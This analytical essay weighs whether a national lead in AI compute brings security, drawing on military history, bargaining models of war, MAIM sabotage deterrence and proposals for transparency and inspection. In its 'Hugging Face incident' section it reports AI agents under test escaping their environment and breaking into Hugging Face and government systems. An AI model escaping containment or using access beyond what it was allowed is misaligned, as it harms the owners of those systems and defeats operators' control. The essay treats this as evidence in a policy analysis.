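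Biddle found several facts that don't fit this explanation. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. US Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s nearly always lost mock battles to a skilled opposing force that simulated older Soviet tanks. The opposing force had the advantage of fighting there all year, but superior equipment did not guarantee a win.

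His own explanation is that advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. At 73 Easting, a map line in the Iraqi desert, three American cavalry troops drove into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and could not stop a modern tank shell. Iraqi forward observers also failed to warn the main force. Many crews had left their tanks after weeks of bombing, and some mistook the first shells for another air raid and ran to the shelters. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

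The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had reconstructed the battle minute by minute in a computer simulation, which let them rerun it, changing one factor at a time.

| American side | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | Badly dug in, no warning | 2 |
| As it was | Badly dug in only | about 2 |
| As it was | No warning only | 5 |
| As it was | Neither | almost 50 |
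| No thermal sights | Badly dug in, no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Badly dug in only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Badly dug in, no warning | 40 |
| Strung-out advance | Badly dug in, no warning | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both errors, they destroyed more than 70 percent of the American force, although the Americans kept every technological advantage. Properly dug-in tanks stayed below ground until their crews could see a target. Until then, the thermal sights could not detect them, and the fight took place at short range.

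The results also show that a weapon has no fixed military value. Thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis made both errors, but 37 when they were badly dug in and had been warned. This is a problem for a standard method of modelling combat, named after the engineer Frederick Lanchester. In its best-known version, each side loses vehicles at a rate proportional to the number of enemy vehicles still firing, so that

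fighting strength = e · N²

where N is the number of vehicles and e is the effectiveness of each one. If A has nine times as many drones as B, then B's drones must each be 81 times as effective for B to be A's equal. On this model, a nine-to-one lead looks unbeatable.

But e is supposed to describe the weapons. If the simulated battle began with 68 American vehicles and the 86 Iraqi ones destroyed in the historical version, fitting the equation to that version makes each American vehicle about 28 times as effective as an Iraqi one. With the same starting numbers, fitting it to the version without Iraqi errors makes them about equal. Both versions use the same weapons, so most of what the equation attributes to American equipment depended on Iraqi errors. The Dupuy Institute notes that nobody has found good empirical support for Lanchester's theory, or for the rule of thumb that an attacker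 needs three times the defender's strength.

These results come from one simulated battle in flat desert, and they mainly concern the losses suffered in winning. Biddle set out to explain why the coalition's losses were so low, and an army that loses 50 vehicles at 73 Easting may still win the war if several divisions are following it. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Biddle* (2006), a blog post on the book, notes that he accepts that numbers and technology sometimes overwhelm skill, and that coalition technology would probably have won in 1991 however the two sides had fought. A supporter of the compute view could accept every result in the table and still expect the better-equipped side to win.

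The losses needed to win matter a good deal to security, though. A state that could win only by losing most of its attacking force will think hard before it attacks, and its rival knows this. The simulation suggests that much of the value of A's better AI depends on how competent B is. A would have a huge advantage if B made mistakes like Iraq's, but a much smaller one otherwise.

### How well do resources predict who wins?

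Statistical studies cover many more contests than Biddle's cases do. Political scientists usually measure a state's material power with an index that averages its shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. The capability ratio compares two states:

capability ratio = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

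In *Military Power*, Biddle wrote that standard measures of relative resources predict military outcomes no better than a coin flip. One such measure is a state's share of the two sides' combined resources, which is 0.9 for a state with nine times its rival's resources and 0.5 for equal states.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested whether material capabilities predict the outcomes of militarized disputes since 1816. These are confrontations in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and each could end in a win for either side or a stalemate. They found that the capability ratio predicted these outcomes barely better than random guessing. They then gave the ratio's six components to a set of machine-learning methods, which could combine them in any way that improved predictions, and judged the results on disputes the methods had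 not seen. The resulting measure, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, predicted outcomes better than the ratio did by an order of magnitude.

The capability ratio predicted almost nothing, but the score that replaced it uses the same material data and performs an order of magnitude better, so information about resources does help to predict outcomes. The method that failed was adding up each side's resources and dividing one total by the other, which is also how people calculate a compute ratio. Because the ratio was such a weak baseline, even the better score may leave most of the outcome unexplained.

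Disputes are also a biased sample of contests. A weak state that expects to lose will usually give way before anyone makes a threat, so some of the clearest successes of material power never enter the data. Disputes tend to occur when each side sees some chance of winning. The study is therefore better evidence about who prevails once states confront each other than about how well superior resources protect a state in general.

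Michael Beckley, also a political scientist, offers the most serious defence of the material view. In his opinion resources do decide contests, and scholars have been counting the wrong ones. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that population and gross domestic product (GDP) are misleading because they count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A huge poor country has to spend most of what it produces on feeding, policing and governing its own people. In the Opium War of 1839 to 1842, China had a much larger economy than Britain and lost badly. Beckley would count net resources, or what remains after these costs, and he approximates them with a simple index:

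net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person = GDP² / population

He found that this index predicts the outcomes of wars and disputes better than GDP or the standard capability index does. If two countries have equal economies but one has four times as many people, the more populous country scores a quarter as high. The index is sensitive to how the economy is measured. At market exchange rates, the US economy is roughly one and a half times the size of China's, and with a quarter of the population, the United States scores about nine times as high. After adjusting for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is about a third larger than that of the United States, and the US score is only a little more than twice China's.

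ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a set of reviews of Beckley's book on American power, explains that he uses GDP per person as a proxy for military efficiency. This may not be a purely material measure, because rich countries have more literate recruits, better officers and more effective organisations as well as better weapons. In an earlier article, Beckley (2010) challenged research that attributes military success to non-material factors such as democracy and culture. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that these factors stopped explaining military power once he held GDP per person constant, and that democracy seemed to be a handicap. He treats the American defeat in Vietnam as an exception. His results are good evidence that rich states fight better, but they can't show how much of this is due to equipment and how much to skill, because GDP per person rises with both.

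Beckley's argument suggests that it is better to count only the computing power a government could use for military purposes. The ratios in use are all gross figures. Most American chips belong to companies that use them for commercial services and research, and a government at war could take over only some of them. Suppose country A has nine units of compute and can use 5 percent of it for military purposes, while country B has one unit and can use 30 percent. A then has 0.45 units for its armed forces and B has 0.3, so a nine-to-one lead shrinks to 1.5 to one. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The real percentages could change the ratio more than any of the disagreements about how many chips China rents.

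### Getting a new technology into use

A state can also own a new technology for years without getting much military benefit from it. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) proposes that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much the innovation costs and whether a state can buy parts of it commercially. Organisational capital is an armed force's ability to change how it works. Innovations that require a lot of money and organisational capital spread slowly, and those who master them early keep their advantage for a long time.

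Britain built the first aircraft carriers during the First World War. But for most of the next two decades its air force controlled the navy's aircraft, and many admirals saw carriers mainly as scouts for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which started later, built their fleets around carriers and overtook Britain. Since then very few countries have managed to run a large carrier force, because buying the ship is easier than training pilots, deck crews and escorts to work together.

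Horowitz's theory partly supports the compute view. Chips are expensive, and if armed forces must also reorganise to use AI well, a leader that buys the chips and reorganises could stay ahead for decades. But the theory also implies that a state with nine times the compute and a rigid military could fall behind, as Britain did.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies, which are useful almost everywhere, than on whether it dominates the newest industries, which many historians emphasise. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools and standardised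 parts through many American industries. American colleges had trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use this technology.

If AI follows this pattern, a country gains less from having the best model in a given month than from its hospitals, factories and armies learning to use good models. Compute still matters because wide use requires many chips for inference, which fits Heim's argument that America's advantage lies in total capacity. But Ding's cases took decades, and the winner was not necessarily safer in the meantime, so a government worried about the next five years can take little reassurance from his theory.

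### Drones in Ukraine and a data centre in the Gulf

In 2021 Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's, and its score on Beckley's index was more than twenty times as high. Russia invaded in February 2022 and failed to take Kyiv, which it had expected to capture within days. Neither figure counts the weapons, money and intelligence that Ukraine received from richer countries, so the war is not a clean test of material power. But Ukraine had received only a small part of that aid when it stopped the advance on Kyiv.

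The war has since become a contest of adaptation, most visibly in drones. Ukrainian units began to use cheap drones that a pilot steers by watching a video feed. Russia jammed the radio links. Both sides then changed frequencies, flew drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, and added software that keeps a drone on its target after it loses contact with the pilot. The other side usually copied or countered each advance within months, so success has depended on how quickly soldiers can tell a manufacturer about a problem and get a modified drone back. At sea, Ukraine used explosive drone boats and missiles to push most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Sevastopol, though it had almost no navy.

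Little of this depended on large data centres because, as Gupta and Reddie noted, the models on such drones are small. Yet the war does not show that material superiority is unimportant. Russia learned too and adopted fibre-optic drones in large numbers. Once both sides can adapt, the one that can make more drones and replace more soldiers has an advantage again. Biddle's argument implies roughly this for two armies of similar skill.

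The Iran war exposed a different weakness of material strength. In 2026 an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre in the Gulf. Data centres are large, hard to hide, and dependent on a steady supply of electricity and cooling. A big one costs billions of dollars, whereas the kind of long-range drone that Iran builds costs tens of thousands. A state with a small fraction of its rival's compute may therefore be able to destroy some of the rival's data centres.

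If a strike like this destroyed a third of A's compute and B lost none, A's lead would shrink from nine to one to six to one. A could also spread its capacity over many sites or defend it, and it would probably hit back at B's data centres, of which B has fewer to lose. But exposed compute is worth less in a war than its share of the world total suggests. Some writers have based a theory of deterrence on this vulnerability, in which states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

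### Military skill is not international oversight

This evidence shows that equipment alone often fails, but it is not a victory for the governance camp, because the institutions that did well in these cases were a state's own. The American cavalry at 73 Easting had good gunnery, disciplined formations and officers who took the initiative. The navies that mastered carriers were willing to reorganise. None of them had let a rival inspect its forces or promised not to use them. Better training does not constrain how a state uses its weapons, so it is not a governance institution as this debate uses the term.

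Well-equipped states have lost to worse-equipped ones, which weakens the claim that compute is sufficient for relative security. Biddle concluded that the United States should not cut military training to pay for faster modernisation, and a defence ministry might reasonably apply this when budgeting for chips. But both kinds of spending are national and competitive, and the ministry could follow his advice without signing any agreement. The case for shared oversight therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as the record of arms control treaties.

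If a count of weapons or chips is a poor guide to who would win, governments will often misjudge their chances, as European leaders did in 1914 and nearly everyone did in 1991. Rendall and colleagues' warning about wars between two confident sides then applies to unequal rivals as well as equal ones. An agreement that only lets A and B count each other's chips would not remove this danger, because neither would learn how well the other could use them.

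### Could AI break the pattern?

Nuclear weapons are an exception to the rule that skill matters as much as equipment. A country with badly trained infantry and a few dozen nuclear missiles that could survive an attack can deter almost anyone from invading it. Horowitz classed nuclear weapons as very expensive but relatively undemanding for the organisations that adopt them. If strategic AI is similar, possession could matter much more than it did with tanks or carriers.

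The nuclear comparison gives less support for the value of a large lead than it first appears. Nuclear weapons protect a state once it has enough of them to retaliate, and more warheads add little. By the same logic, B's security would depend on whether its AI passed some threshold, and A's nine-to-one ratio would matter only if it kept B below that threshold or let A destroy B's means of retaliation. Nuclear weapons also didn't win ordinary wars for their owners. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, both against opponents that had none.

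AI could supply the skill itself. Every technology in Biddle's cases needed trained people to operate it. An AI system that plans an attack, coordinates artillery with tanks and detects that an outpost has gone silent would do much of what he calls force employment. More compute would then provide more skill, and the distinction between equipment and its use would start to disappear.

Advice alone probably would not have saved the Iraqi army. Armies had known for decades that tanks should be dug in, and a one-word radio message could have raised the alarm, but the Republican Guard lacked an organisation that made its soldiers do either. An AI adviser could have sent reminders, but commanders might still have ignored them or been afraid to act without orders from above. The pattern is less likely to hold where AI replaces the soldiers, as in drones that keep watch and fire without a crew,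 or cyber operations carried out entirely in software. There, a state with nine times the compute might be able to field nine times as many skilled operators.

But software is easier to copy than a well-trained army. Iraq could not have bought the habits of an American cavalry regiment in 1991, but B might distil or steal A's best military model, or develop its own several months later. B's forces would then stop making the errors that A's better weapons need to be effective. In the simulation of 73 Easting, correcting only the Iraqi errors raised American losses from two vehicles to almost 50.

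## Does a lead in AI make a state safer?

Suppose that A's nine-to-one lead gives it better AI, and that better AI wins wars. The compute camp still needs its fourth claim, that this power gives A relative security. A gains its power over months or years, and B can act before A has finished, so the claim isn't true by definition, even though a stronger state is better able to defeat its rivals.

### What a lead offers

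A large lead in AI should make attacks on the leading state less likely to succeed, which gives a rival less reason to try. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Parrack argues that the American lead would let the United States put several AI defenders against every AI attacker that China deploys, and still outnumber China's AIs everywhere else. But the political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues, notes that even a tiny chance of success can make an attack worth trying if it costs very little. Some ways of attacking AI projects are very cheap.

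A lead may also help in negotiations, because a state that will do well without an agreement can hold out for a better one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to extend its lead over China partly for this reason. But the leverage is probably limited against a nuclear-armed rival. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, gives the example of North Korea, which has kept its nuclear weapons even though its economy is minuscule next to America's. Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can win.

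Fearon doubts that AI will change this. To disarm B, A would have to destroy B's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, with a plan it could never fully test. If he is right, A could use its lead to win disputes over things B cares about less, but not to dictate terms on B's vital interests.

The third benefit of a lead is time, which could also improve mutual security. Fist and colleagues think a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks of AI that does its own research. If that research became dangerous enough, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer, or to spreading existing AI faster. They are not certain that the benefits of this pacing outweigh the downsides. Parrack is more confident, partly because accidents also slow a laboratory down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and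 a cancelled release have each delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might lose little time.

How much safety a lead can buy depends on how fast safety research makes progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the chance that AI is safe as

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where τ is the time spent on safety and λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If λ is 1 per year, a laboratory that waits six months before building a dangerous system has a 39 percent chance of making it safe, and one that waits two years has an 86 percent chance. If λ is 0.2, six months gives less than 10 percent. Nobody knows the real value of λ. With an American lead of roughly half a year in models, a low value would mean that the lead buys very little safety.

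The leader also has to use the time its lead provides for safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that competition gives a state reasons to put most of its human and AI labour into increasing capabilities and fending off adversaries. That leaves less for the safety research that is supposed to make the race survivable. A government that has treated every month of its lead as vital may find it hard to give up any of that lead for safety.

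### Why a rival might attack first

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is that each side has private information about its strength and an incentive to exaggerate it. The other is the commitment problem, which can cause war even if each government knows exactly how strong the other is.

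In a simple version of his model, states A and B divide benefits worth one unit in total each year, such as territory or favourable trade terms. B is the declining state. If it fights now, it wins with probability p, and the winner takes all the benefits from then on. War lowers B's payoff by c that year and every year after. If B waits a year, its chance of winning falls to p − D and stays there. The discount factor d is the value B places on next year's benefits relative to this year's, so 0.9 means they are worth 90 percent as much.

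The value to B of fighting now is

(p − c) / (1 − d)

A can try to buy peace. The most it can offer this year is everything, which is worth one. But from next year A will be stronger, and it will then concede only what B could get by fighting at that point, p − D − c. The most that B can expect from waiting is therefore

1 + d(p − D − c) / (1 − d)

B attacks if fighting now is worth more than waiting, which simplifies to

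dD > (1 − d)(1 − p + c)

If p is 0.5, c is 0.1 and d is 0.9, B attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by about 7 percentage points or more. With a fall of exactly 7 points, war is worth 4.00 to B and waiting is worth 3.97, even if A hands over all of this year's benefits to keep the peace. If B cares less about the future and d is 0.5, the fall would have to be at least 60 points. B has only 50 to lose, so it never attacks.

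| Discount factor d | Fall that triggers an attack, c = 0.1 | Fall that triggers an attack, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 points | 4 points |
| 0.9 | 7 points | 9 points |
| 0.8 | 15 points | none |
| 0.7 | 26 points | none |
| 0.5 | none | none |

The trigger depends heavily on how fast the change happens. A discount factor of 0.9 a year is about 0.95 for six months, so if A's advantage arrived in six months instead of a year, the trigger would drop from 7 points to about 3. Rapid AI progress would therefore be dangerous even if it gave A only a modest advantage. When B is patient, tripling the damage from war raises the trigger only from 7 points to 9, because A can later demand more from a rival that would suffer more in a war.

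As Fearon explains, B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. This danger differs from Jervis's security dilemma because neither government has to be aggressive or mistaken about the other's motives. Reassuring B about A's intentions would therefore not remove it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

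That conclusion assumes that each government is a single decision-maker, that both are certain the shift is coming, and that a successful attack stops it for good. In practice, B might only delay A's AI by a year. The conclusion also assumes that war does little enough damage to be worth winning. If c is larger than p, B never attacks, however large the fall, and nuclear retaliation could easily raise c above p in a full-scale war.

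The historical evidence is mixed. In 1914, German leaders were more willing to risk war because they feared that Russia would soon become too strong, but Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the war. The early nuclear age is probably a closer comparison. Powell (2006) describes Eisenhower weighing a preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1953, before it had a large nuclear force, and the United States later considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, though both were about to gain far more than 7 points. Mueller also notes that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it quickly, in which case an attack would be counterproductive.

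### Where an institution could change the result

An agreement could remove B's reason to attack by limiting how much B's chance of winning a war would fall. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its own new strength, or transfer some of it, to avoid an attack. European powers did something similar when a state that gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. If A's new AI would lower B's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but a limit on A's chips kept the drop to 5, B would prefer to wait.

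An agreement could also slow the shift. Powell shows that whether B attacks depends on how large the shift is in each period compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, B attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by 20 percentage points in one year, but not if it falls by 5 points a year for four years. A slower shift could therefore make A safer from B as well as from its own AI.

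Giving B more bargaining power has an even larger effect. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its rival with the least it will accept. Powell analyzes a version where the declining state makes the offers. With the same odds, discount factor and initial costs of war, B then attacks only if its chance of winning falls by more than 33 percentage points, instead of 7. Shared oversight could have a similar effect if it gave B a real say over what A does with its AI.

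It is difficult to ensure that A will still respect B's say once A is strong enough to ignore it. A limit on chips has an advantage over a promise of good behaviour because it restricts the power that would tempt A to break the promise. But A could later abandon the limit, so B would need enough warning to respond.

Some agreements would also create a commitment problem. If B gave up chips or closed data centres in return for concessions, it would weaken its position in the next negotiation. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Powell's analysis suggests that states can avoid this danger by making concessions in small steps, as long as no step shifts the military balance too far.

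### Deterrence by sabotage

B has options between war and accepting A's lead, such as a cyberattack. In the model, a 5-point fall is too small to justify a war, but B would still lose about 0.45 units over the following years. A cyberattack with an even chance of preventing that loss would be worth launching if B's losses from launching it were less than about 0.22 units, or a fifth of one year's benefits. This calculation ignores retaliation by A.

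In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. According to the theory, if one state tries to gain unilateral dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. States expect this, so none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

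A rival's spies would first learn what an AI project is doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly damage its training data, model weights or chips, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then strike data centres with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence against all this is impractical. Putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the data centre would still be exposed to hackers and insiders.

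Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a lead would be partly self-defeating, because the closer a state came to dominance, the more reason its rivals would have to sabotage its AI. MAIM works only if data centres stay vulnerable, so the plan includes understandings not to fortify them, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Each state also has to know that its rivals are ready to attack and what would provoke them. And rivals have to be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service, or they might attack both.

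MAIM therefore needs considerable transparency. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a facility was creating dangerous new models. They say deterrence doesn't require lengthy treaty negotiations, but their more stable version of it includes mutual inspections and perhaps a joint off-switch. These are governance institutions of the kind the other camp wants.

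It is doubtful that rivals could see enough of each other's progress. Mueller, writing about preventive attacks in general, expects outsiders to find it hard to monitor progress towards AGI precisely. An important advance might be a better training method that changes nothing visible from a satellite. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that spying on AI companies is easy, because at most of them a single unpatched flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough. That may be true today, but Parrack wants American laboratories to use the time gained by pacing to protect themselves from foreign spies. If they succeeded, they would also block the espionage that MAIM relies on for China to monitor them, and inspections would have to replace it.

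The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, which could lead quickly to superintelligence. But AI is taking over research gradually, and they don't say when a rival should act. Under their theory, a state can expect sabotage whenever a rival believes the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. A precise red line would reduce the uncertainty, but Mueller warns that it would let an opponent safely go right up to the line, and that leaders dislike binding themselves to a response. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify the levels of escalation, but concede that defining thresholds is an open-ended problem without a purely technical fix.

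Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Mueller warns that preventive attacks between the United States and China could trigger a major war, directly or indirectly. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce this danger by developing better cyberattacks, so that they need not use missiles, and by building data centres far from cities. But the victim of a secret attack may blame the wrong country or think that its training run went badly, and an attack cannot deter a rival that never learns of it.

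Protecting A's AI from attack also conflicts with keeping MAIM stable. Mueller's options for protecting American AI include hardening facilities, hiding them and building spares, but under MAIM each could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A could instead threaten to damage B's AI in return, but if B were losing the race, it might gladly accept that exchange because it would have less to lose.

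Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) seems more plausible as a warning than as a system states could rely on. It gives good reasons to think that a rival could interfere with an open attempt at dominance, which weakens the claim that a large lead is enough to make a state secure. But it doesn't show that each side would recognise such an attempt in time or keep its response limited.

### How rivalry reduces safety

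The two sides may race even if neither attacks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain if it wins, and 1, which prevents disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

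Suppose A is ahead of B in skill by a gap g and both know it. If A chooses safety s, B can win by choosing a level just below s − g, which gives B an expected value of about s − g. If B lets A win, it gets s(1 − e). B will therefore overtake A if s is greater than g/e, and the most safety that A can choose without losing is

s = g / e

with a maximum of one. If A leads by 0.2 and enmity is total, A chooses a safety level of 0.2, leaving an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50 percent, and if it is 0.2, A can afford to be completely safe.

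This formula offers some support to both camps. A larger lead makes the leader safer, as the compute camp argues. But halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead, so an institution that made losing less terrible could improve safety as much as a bigger lead would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model to study one such institution, a commitment by companies to share extreme profits from AI.

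More information can make the race more dangerous. In a model where two teams have total enmity and random skill levels between 0 and 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows any team's skill, including its own. If everyone's skill is public, the winner's safety averages only about 0.33. Teams that know they are close cut safety heavily, because a small reduction in safety could decide the race. Public knowledge helps only if the skill gap is larger than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. Safety also falls as more teams compete. With five teams, it averages 0.2 without information and about 0.17 with it.

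A model by Fudenberg and Koh, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives the opposite result. Two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This is probably because each firm slows down only while it can see the other doing the same. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team makes one choice and there is no agreement to check. News that two rivals are nearly level could therefore increase the danger if they have no agreement, while evidence that each is keeping to an agreed pace could reduce it.

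A government can't use either model to work out how much safer its own lead will make it, since nobody can measure skill or enmity on these scales. A national lead also doesn't end the race between companies inside a country. The United States may be far ahead of China in compute while its leading companies are nearly level with one another, and the gap that matters to each of them is the one to the next company. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites research by Bueno de Mesquita and others which found that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

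Rivalry may also lead officials to accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race could accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

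### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Parrack, OpenAI's agents also entered several government systems over the summer, including some in Australia, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. OpenAI is a leading laboratory in the country with the most compute. Being ahead of China did not prevent the July break-in, and OpenAI was exposed to this danger partly because its models were so capable.

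The incident did not come close to a loss of control that would threaten a state, and a large lead would make it easier to stop and fix such problems. But extra chips would not have kept the agents inside their test environment, and running more copies of the same agents would have meant more to contain.

If American AI agents escaped their operators' control and broke into a Chinese data centre during a crisis, the Chinese government could mistake the accident for deliberate sabotage of its AI. The US government might not immediately know which it was either. A larger American lead would probably make an accident harder to believe, because China would already expect the United States to use its advantage.

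## The argument for transparency, shared oversight and limits on coercion

An agreed way of reporting AI accidents could stop a government from mistaking an accident for sabotage. The governance camp argues from dangers like this, which come from what governments fear or don't know about each other.

The argument has four premises: fear and uncertainty cause much of the danger between states that have strategic AI, institutions can reduce both, each side can check whether the other is following the institutions' rules, and those rules will hold even if one side is much stronger. The conclusion is that without such institutions, both sides remain exposed to war, domination and loss of control, however their computing capacity compares.

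The three kinds of institution address different failures. Transparency should prevent misjudgement. If B believes that A is six months from a system that could disable B's missiles, when A is three years away, B may attack. Shared oversight should prevent cheating and unsafe development. Inspectors with a right of entry could report a secret project before it finishes, and a joint body could stop a training run that one government was tempted to allow. Limits on coercive use should stop a state that is openly and legally ahead from using its lead to subjugate others. Limits that keep humans in charge of decisions to attack should also prevent wars in which two automated systems react to each other.

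Transparency, shared oversight and limits on coercion don't work well without one another. Transparency alone could cause a war if a declining state learned that its rival was about to overtake it. With inspections but no limits on use, B would learn exactly how strong A was, but A would still be free to exploit that strength. Without inspections, nobody could check whether states were keeping to the limits. Supporters therefore have to ask for all three, which makes their programme harder to negotiate.

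### Why nobody can count on winning

Eric Drexler has developed the fullest version of the argument in a series of essays. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that no government can be confident of winning one. New training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result, so a lead in chips may not last. As AI takes over more AI research, experiments take fewer resources and sudden advances become more likely. Governments also don't know what their rivals know. In 2023 American investigators discovered Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. Since nobody has seen a war between two sides with advanced AI, even a state with clearly better systems can't be sure how they would perform in one.

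Drexler adds that becoming confident of winning would be dangerous, because the losing side might regard defeat as a threat to its existence. In one option he describes, the losing side could detonate a nuclear weapon high above the sea near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected electronics, including data centres, for hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone, and the attacker might gamble that the victim would retaliate only in kind.

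These are good reasons for doubt, but a government that is unsure of winning may still think its odds are good. A better training method also helps the side with more chips, so uncertainty about methods doesn't make the contest even. Drexler's argument works best against a government that plans as if victory were assured. Persuading a government that puts its chance of winning at 75 percent also requires showing what the alternative is worth.

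### Drexler's alternative

The alternative starts with structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Drexler co-wrote with eight others, set out the idea and applied it to privacy. His later essay *Security without Dystopia* lists ways to control what an observer learns. A system can remove identifying details, allow only certain questions, limit how many questions anyone asks, or release records only after a delay. It can require several parties to approve a sensitive search. It can also let AI examine secret data inside a sealed environment and report only a specific threat. The United States and the Soviet Union used simpler versions when they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites, with limits on how often inspectors could come and what they could see.

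For A and B, such a system might let inspectors ask ten times a year whether a data centre had trained a model above an agreed size, and get a yes or no without ever seeing the model. Drexler acknowledges that large systems of this kind would be complex, would have to keep working under attack, and would need a design that each side trusted.

Other proposals would involve much more disclosure. The forum post *total research transparency would be nice* discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a research group, under which rivals would let each other see all their AI research. According to Lawfare, a national security publication, the group's roadmap "AI 2040" includes a similar arrangement between the United States and China, intended to prevent a race. Complete openness would make secret projects harder to disguise, but it would also give each side the other's best methods, so a government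 that believed it was ahead would probably refuse.

The second part of Drexler's plan is defensive stability, in which states deploy so many defensive systems that attacking becomes pointless. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he argues that states could achieve this if AI greatly expands what factories can produce and inspectors can confirm that nobody is building large offensive forces. Defence wouldn't have to be cheaper than offence, weapon for weapon, because states could field far more defences than any attacker could overcome.

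The plan depends on factories and inspection systems that don't yet exist. A state that finished its defences first could attack without fearing retaliation, so Drexler wants the deployment to be coordinated. Elsewhere he writes that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", and gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere to stop engineered pandemics. That claim depends mostly on the resources being "properly positioned", and he grants that monitoring on this scale could have dystopian results. Defensive stability also conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

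The third part is what Drexler calls a late pivot. He considers it unrealistic to ask governments to stop competing now, so analysts would first prepare detailed plans for defence and verification, and the rivals would look for common ground in unofficial talks. Leaders would then have plans ready to adopt when the risks of racing became frightening enough. The military AI and factories built for the race could produce defences, so defence companies and armed forces would have less reason to resist the change. He thinks it might take years, or only months if AI moves fast.

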